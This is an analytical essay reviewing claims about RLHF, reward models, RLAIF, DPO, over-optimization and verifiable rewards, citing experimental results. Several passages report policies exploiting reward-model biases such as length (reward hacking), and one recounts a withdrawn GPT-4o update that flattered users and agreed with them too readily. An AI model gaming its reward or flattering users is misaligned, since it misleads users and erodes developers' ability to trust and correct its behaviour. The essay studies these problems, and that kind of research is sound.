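The evidence for accuracy is weaker. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and the Reddit labelers 72%. In one case, the Reddit labelers split four to three over two summaries of a post by a woman who was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother. Four chose the summary that covered more of her worries but said she had doubts about trying on dresses, which she hadn't quite said. Three chose the one that was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law.

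These comparisons also took effort. Stiennon and colleagues gave labelers paid training, held office hours and sometimes called them to discuss disagreements. Before seeing a post, labelers had to write down what they took each summary to mean. The researchers agreed on only about 65% of the hardest pairs and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of the pairs they had discussed. So some of the disagreement probably came from one reader missing something, though discussion also gives people a chance to persuade each other.

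This shows that an easy task can still produce noisy labels. The papers have no equivalent measure for written examples, so we can't conclude that those are more accurate.

Noise may matter less than Wolfe's argument suggests. When Stiennon and colleagues removed comparisons that labelers were unsure about, the reward model got worse, and removing the labelers with the poorest agreement didn't help either. A large set of imperfect comparisons was more useful than a smaller, cleaner one. This fits the claim that comparisons are valuable because people can make many of them, but the claim that they are more accurate than written examples remains unsupported.

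### Can a model pass its annotators?

Wolfe thinks annotators' writing ability limits an SFT model but not an RLHF model, because people can recognize better responses than they can write. He quotes Meta's Llama 2 researchers, who say a model could explore kinds of writing that even the best annotators wouldn't think of. The quote describes a possibility rather than a measured result.

Labelers in the Reddit experiment preferred the RLHF models' summaries to human ones, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the human summaries were quick lines written by Reddit users, not by the annotators. Stiennon and colleagues also asked labelers to make small edits to improve existing summaries, some by Reddit users and some by SFT models, and other people preferred the edited version 84% of the time. Labelers could apparently write better than the Reddit users the model beat, but nobody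 tested the model against the labelers' best work.

Wolfe also understates how much human writing the training data contained. He says a language model generates all the responses people compare. But about 44% of the comparisons for the final Reddit reward models included the Reddit author's own summary, and one of Wolfe's own footnotes lists human-written summaries among the sources.

A later test was less favorable to InstructGPT. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), evaluators preferred InstructGPT's summaries to human-written ones only 35% of the time, compared with 51% for a supervised method. That method finetuned a model on machine-written summaries that had been revised using people's written feedback. Supervised learning therefore doesn't have to be limited by what annotators can write, because a model can write the examples too.

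#### When judging is easier than generating

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) examine the related question of why one would train a reward model when a policy could learn directly from the same comparisons. The reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from. Responses the policy generates later add no such information, because the reward model labels them.

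The puzzle has a neat mathematical form. Suppose a policy maximizes the reward $r(x,y)$ plus a bonus for keeping its output varied. With no other limits, the best policy gives each response the probability

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ to the same prompt, $Z(x)$ cancels:

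$$\log \pi_r(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_r(y_l \mid x) = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$$

The reward model's loss depends only on the right-hand side, so a policy could learn from the same comparisons by using the left-hand side instead. Swamy and colleagues prove that training the policy directly in this way and training a reward model first lead to the same policy if training is perfect and the available reward models match the available policies exactly. They prove a similar result for training with a KL penalty, under some further assumptions.

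In practice, using a reward model does help. The experiments repeated the Reddit summarization task with open models called Pythia and used the same training algorithm, DPO, for both routes. One policy learned directly from the stored comparisons. The other wrote 25 summaries of each post and learned from the ones the reward model scored best and worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, the second policy consistently won, by 10 to 12 percentage points across different amounts of data.

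They then tried to rule out other explanations for the gain. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the second route barely helped, so the gain didn't seem to come from having more samples. The gain also persisted when all the training comparisons came from one model's summaries. They favor the explanation that a rule for judging summaries can be simpler than a rule for writing them, so a network can learn the judging rule from fewer examples. In the earlier council example, a reward model has to detect that "rejected" contradicts the article, while a policy has to choose a good word at every point in the sentence.

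This predicts that the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing, and they tested that in two ways. First, they limited summaries to two words, which left little to plan, and the advantage shrank to about one percentage point. Second, they replaced the preference labels with a version of ROUGE, and the advantage disappeared. To judge by ROUGE, a model needs the human reference summary, and a model that has the reference can simply write it out.

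These are good tests because the explanation could easily have failed them. But they compare two ways of learning from preferences, neither of which is SFT. They also concern a gap between what two networks can learn from the same data, while Wolfe describes a gap between what a person can judge and what that person can write. Swamy and colleagues give a plausible reason why reward models are useful, but whether RLHF lets a model surpass its annotators is a separate question. The evidence in the post is consistent with that claim but doesn't establish it.

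### How accurate are reward models?

Wolfe calls reward models "surprisingly accurate" at capturing quality, and measures this by their agreement with annotators. For pairs of summaries written by the same model, Stiennon and colleagues report these rates:

| Summaries compared | Two labelers agree | 6.7B reward model agrees with labeler | ROUGE agrees with labeler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, 1.3B SFT model | 68.6% | 70.8% | 57.7% |
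| Reddit, 6.7B SFT model | 70.8% | 69.7% | 56.9% |
| Reddit, 6.7B RLHF model | 60.4% | 62.3% | 49.9% |
| News, 6.7B SFT model | 66.9% | 66.5% | 55.2% |

The reward model predicts a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler does, and much better than ROUGE does. InstructGPT's reward models performed similarly, predicting 72.4% of choices by labelers whose data they were trained on and 69.6% of choices by new labelers. These results establish Wolfe's claim in a narrow sense. However, the reward model agrees with labelers least when comparing the RLHF model's own summaries, the kind of text that reinforcement learning produces. Labelers probably found those pairs harder too, though the figure for their agreement with each other there is uncertain by about six points.

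A reward model could agree with labelers more often than they agree with each other. If two labelers agree 72.6% of the time, a perfect predictor of the majority's choice would match a single labeler between about 73% and 84% of the time. The low figure applies if everyone agrees on some pairs and chooses at random on the rest, and the high figure applies if all pairs are equally hard. The Reddit data suggest some room for improvement. On the 1.3-billion-parameter SFT model's summaries, the majority choice of a panel matched individual labelers 74.4% of the time, while the reward model matched them 70.8% of the time.

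The reward model also had clear weaknesses, although it almost always detected when someone had swapped the people's roles in a summary. When labelers improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the better version higher only 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time. The model scored a post's title above the same title written twice only 58% of the time.

Wolfe is right that reward models become more accurate with scale, but they improve slowly. Across seven reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, doubling the number of comparisons added about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy, and doubling the model's size added about 1.8. If that rate held, gaining five points from data alone would take more than 20 times as many comparisons.

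Newer tests often measure whether a reward model prefers correct answers, which aren't always the ones labelers like. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly gave reward models one good response and three worse ones, so guessing would score 25%. The best of more than 100 models scored 84.1% overall but only 66.3% on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". Scores averaged about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. Researchers were still using the newer test in 2026, for example in *Beyond Rubrics*.

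Wolfe concludes that because reward models are accurate, training against them tends to work well. Other findings make that inference less secure. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after RLHF. Malik and colleagues found that scores on their own benchmark were a good guide to how well a reward model picks the best of 16 finished responses, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models. The scores were a less reliable guide to results with PPO. When they trained policies with 17 reward models, very poor ones gave poor results, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 did about equally well. Some of the highest scorers did much worse because they came from a different model family or stage of training than the policy.

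## Costs, limits and later changes to the method

Near the end of the post, Wolfe lists four drawbacks of RLHF. It needs a lot of human preference data, it can struggle when alignment criteria conflict, it is unstable, and it is more complicated than supervised learning. He offers at least one newer method as a remedy for each. He leaves out over-optimization, even though it seems at least as serious and one of his two main papers demonstrates it.

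### The price of preference data

Wolfe illustrates the expense with Llama 2, which used more than a million human comparisons. In *RLAIF*, another post in the newsletter, he contrasts this with 100,000 examples for SFT and says that RLHF usually takes about ten times as many labels as SFT. He credits the figures to Meta's website. *Llama 2* gives a much lower number for SFT. Meta began with public instruction data, then collected 27,540 examples and stopped because the results were already good. The website's figure may reflect a different way of counting, but by the paper's figures Meta collected about 51 comparisons for every SFT example.

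That ratio was partly Meta's choice. Its researchers checked 180 human-written examples against the SFT model's answers and found that the model's were often just as good, so they moved annotators to comparing answers. RLHF can work with far fewer comparisons than the million Meta decided to pay for. OpenAI used about 65,000 for its Reddit summaries.

Wolfe's remedy is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model supplies some or all of the preference labels. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model supplied the harmlessness labels by judging each pair of responses against one of 16 written principles, while people still supplied the helpfulness labels.

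Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, replaced all the human labels and compared the results directly. For summarization, they showed Google's PaLM 2 Large a Reddit post with two summaries, had it write out its reasoning, and then had it answer "1" or "2". They used the probabilities of the two answers, such as 60% and 40%, as the label. The order of the summaries could affect the model's choice, so they ran every pair both ways round and averaged. They trained one policy with these labels and another with human labels, and asked people to rank the results. RLHF and RLAIF both tend to produce longer responses, so they also adjusted for length:

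| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, adjusted for length | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF preferred to SFT | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| RLHF preferred to SFT | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

The two methods performed about equally well, though the adjustment removed more than half of their advantage over SFT on summaries. On a third task, avoiding harmful replies, people judged 88% of the RLAIF policy's responses harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for SFT. The human labels for that task came from Anthropic's crowdworkers, who often disagreed with the company's researchers, so they may have been a weak baseline.

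Lee and colleagues estimated that a label costs $0.06 from a model and $0.67 from a person. At those prices, labeling Meta's 1.4 million comparisons would have cost about $85,000 with a model or $950,000 with people. Meta probably paid more, because the estimate assumes short summaries and leaves out the cost of training annotators.

This is good evidence for RLAIF on tasks the labeling model already handles well. On summaries where human labelers were confident, PaLM 2's choices matched theirs 78% of the time. The result is weaker evidence for tasks where the labeling model makes mistakes, since the policy would be trained on those mistakes too.

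### Conflicting criteria

Safe RLHF, a 2023 method from Josef Dai and colleagues, trains one model to score helpfulness as a reward and another to score harm as a cost. Training then raises the reward while keeping the average cost below a set limit.

Wolfe says that developers typically avoid the conflict by training a separate reward model for each criterion, as Meta did. Meta's two models learned different things. On comparisons about helpfulness, the helpfulness model picked the response that people preferred 63.2% of the time, and the safety model only 56.2%. Developers who use separate models still have to decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety, either by choosing how to combine the scores or, with Safe RLHF, by choosing where to set the limit.

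### Simpler training: Pairwise PPO and DPO

Reinforcement learning for the larger Reddit summarization model took Stiennon and colleagues about 320 GPU-days, which was a good reason to look for a simpler method. Wolfe describes two attempts. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) trains on the difference between two responses' scores, because adding the same number to both scores doesn't change the preference they represent but can change what PPO learns.

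Direct preference optimization (DPO) goes further and removes both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning loop. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual RLHF goal of a high reward with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. The best policy for a given reward $r$ follows a version of the formula from Swamy and colleagues' work that also includes the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT model:

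$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Nobody can practically compute $Z(x)$, because it is a sum over every possible response, but it cancels as before when this expression goes into the reward model's loss. What remains is the DPO loss:

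$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The loss falls as the preferred response $y_w$ becomes more likely, relative to the reference model, than the rejected response $y_l$. At the start, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the term in brackets is zero and the loss is about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls only to about 0.63. To match the reward model in the earlier example, which gave the preferred response a 69% chance, the policy would have to shift the odds between the two responses by a factor of about 3,000. Small changes to each token's probability can produce a shift that large, because a response's probability is the product of the probabilities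 of all its tokens. A larger $\beta$ would require a smaller shift, which is how DPO keeps the policy near its starting point.

Each update raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with a stronger adjustment when the policy has the pair in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate. The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so it can fall while both become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster.

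### Is DPO "equally performant"?

Wolfe calls DPO a simpler and more stable alternative that is "equally performant". The original DPO paper supports this for models of up to 6 billion parameters. When judged by GPT-4, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. The evidence on dialogue was thinner, because Rafailov and colleagues couldn't find settings at which an existing PPO model beat the base model, and used the best of 128 sampled responses as a rough substitute for PPO.

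Later work found a clear weakness in DPO's basic, offline form. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared training on stored responses with training on responses the policy generates during training, using IPO, a loss related to DPO's, for both. Training on fresh responses reached higher peak performance on all four datasets and generally gave better results at the same distance from the SFT model.

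The reason wasn't obvious, since both versions learned from the same human preferences. Tang and colleagues tested several explanations, including narrow coverage or poor responses in the stored data and policies that were too small, but none accounted for the gap. The policies trained on stored data were better at telling which of two responses people preferred, but worse at writing good ones. Using stored responses that resembled the SFT model's own did help. The experiment isolates the effect of where the responses come from, so it doesn't directly test DPO against PPO, and a model judged the responses.

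Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues came closer to a direct test in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025). They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO and with GRPO. GRPO is a relative of PPO that has no value function and instead compares each response's reward with the average for several responses to the same prompt. The starting model got 47.4% of 500 math problems right. DPO raised this to 53.7% with stored responses and 58.7% with fresh ones, while GRPO raised it to 58.1%. DPO did just as well (58.9%) when the model that wrote the responses was up to 100 training steps out of date. For general requests, with AI judges, DPO's scores on two benchmarks were 56.6% and 45.6% higher, in relative terms, with fresh responses than with stored ones.

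So Wolfe's claim holds for the DPO loss but not for the simple procedure he describes. Getting the full benefit requires generating new responses during training and judging them. Lanchantin and colleagues used an answer checker for math, but for general requests they used a reward model, which DPO was supposed to eliminate. They also often saw DPO training suddenly diverge until they changed an optimizer setting, so "more stable" needs qualification too. Wolfe returned to the subject in September 2025 with a post on the gap between online and offline training.

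### Over-optimization

Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarization policies against an early reward model, varying the KL penalty so that some moved much further from the SFT model than others. Labelers then compared the summaries with the Reddit authors' own. A little optimization improved the summaries, but with more, labelers liked them less even as the reward model kept predicting improvement. Eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. Wolfe doesn't discuss this result, though he does discuss the results on reward model size and data, which are on the same page of the paper. Optimizing for ROUGE also made summaries worse eventually, but their quality peaked sooner and at a lower level, so the learned reward was still the better one.

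Measuring this properly with people would take a huge number of labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost by letting a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project play the role of the humans. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They could then optimize against a small model and use the gold model to see what happened to "real" quality. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

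$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

For best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score, it followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

In both formulas, $a$ describes the early gains and $b$ how quickly over-optimization cancels them. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, for example, the best-of-$n$ score peaks at $d = 2$ and returns to its starting value at $d = 4$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted results for $n$ up to 60,000.

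Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Larger policies gained less from the training but didn't over-optimize more. The KL penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve without improving the gold score at any given distance, so in that experiment a developer could have got the same benefit by stopping training sooner. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

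How much further do more labels let a developer go? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give an approximate answer. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on the KL divergence, the improvement grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

If $K$, which measures distance from the starting policy, is smaller than $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, extra labels don't help. If $\log M$ is smaller, moving further from the starting policy doesn't help and may do harm. Bounds of this form are proven for a simplified model, and they also fit experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. Ignoring constants, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million would raise the achievable improvement by only about 22%. Cheaper labels from RLAIF would therefore delay over-optimization only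 slightly.

Another approach is to reuse existing labels instead of collecting new ones. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) retrain the reward model to keep it accurate as the policy changes, giving more weight to the old comparisons most relevant to the current policy.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO-type methods, which drop the reward model, also over-optimize, and that the formula for reinforcement learning fits their results well. Correcting for length didn't prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse.

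### When people reward the wrong thing

Gao's experiments treat the labeler as always right, so they can't show what happens when people give high ratings to responses that are bad for them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

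A more accurate model of those ratings wouldn't have helped, because the ratings favored agreeable answers. It wouldn't have prevented persuasive errors either. A reward model that perfectly predicted the choices of Anthropic's crowdworkers would still have rewarded the broken web links that few of them checked. Stiennon and colleagues had warned that someone could use human feedback to make a model more persuasive and manipulate people's beliefs, and they suggested training AI systems to help people evaluate outputs that are hard to judge.

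This is a bigger problem for Wolfe's argument than any of the four drawbacks he lists. His case for RLHF depends on people recognizing good responses, which they fail to do in these cases.

### Simpler algorithms and other sources of reward

Wolfe's later posts move away from PPO. In his September 2025 post on REINFORCE, a much older algorithm, he argues that simpler methods can match PPO. REINFORCE can treat a whole response as one action and make it more likely if its reward exceeds a baseline, or less likely if it doesn't. Lee and colleagues had already used a version of REINFORCE to compare RLAIF and RLHF, because it was simpler than PPO and worked well enough.

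The source of the reward has changed more than the algorithm. In a 2026 overview of reinforcement learning for language models, Wolfe treats RLHF and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as two ways of supplying the reward. In RLVR, a program checks the response, for example by comparing a math answer with the known solution or running tests on code. He says reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing what the developer wanted, is a much lower risk with RLVR.

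The experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues mostly support him. Their policies exploited the reward model's bias toward long answers, so responses to general requests kept getting longer. The math checker had no such bias, but it needed some care because it had to count 2/4, 1/2 and 0.5 as the same answer. The researchers also left out multiple-choice questions, where a model can earn the reward by guessing.

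RLVR doesn't replace preference training, though. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained only on general requests, accuracy on the 500 math problems fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training only on math did little to improve answers to general requests. Training on both improved those answers and kept nearly all of the math gain, with 57.3% accuracy.

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 with a published training recipe, also used both. An earlier stage of reinforcement learning concentrated on reasoning problems with checkable answers. The final stage added reward models based on human preferences to make the model more helpful and less harmful on general requests. In InstructGPT, all of the reinforcement learning was preference training.

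Many requests, such as those for advice or a short story, have no answer that a program can check. Wolfe's February 2026 post covers rubric-based rewards for these tasks. A rubric lists what a good response should do, and a language model grades the response against it. For a summary of the council news story, one item might be to say that the council approved the budget, and another to add nothing that isn't in the article.

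Lee and colleagues had tested a simpler version of this idea without a detailed checklist. A language model rated each response from 1 to 10 during training, with no separate reward model. This avoids the problem of a reward model trained on an older policy's responses. People preferred the resulting summaries to the SFT model's 74% of the time, or 65% after adjusting for length. But the grader is still a language model, so a policy can learn to write text that it overrates. Specific criteria probably make that harder, especially when they concern facts in a source text, but a vague rubric item like "gives thoughtful advice" leaves almost as much room for error as an ordinary reward model.
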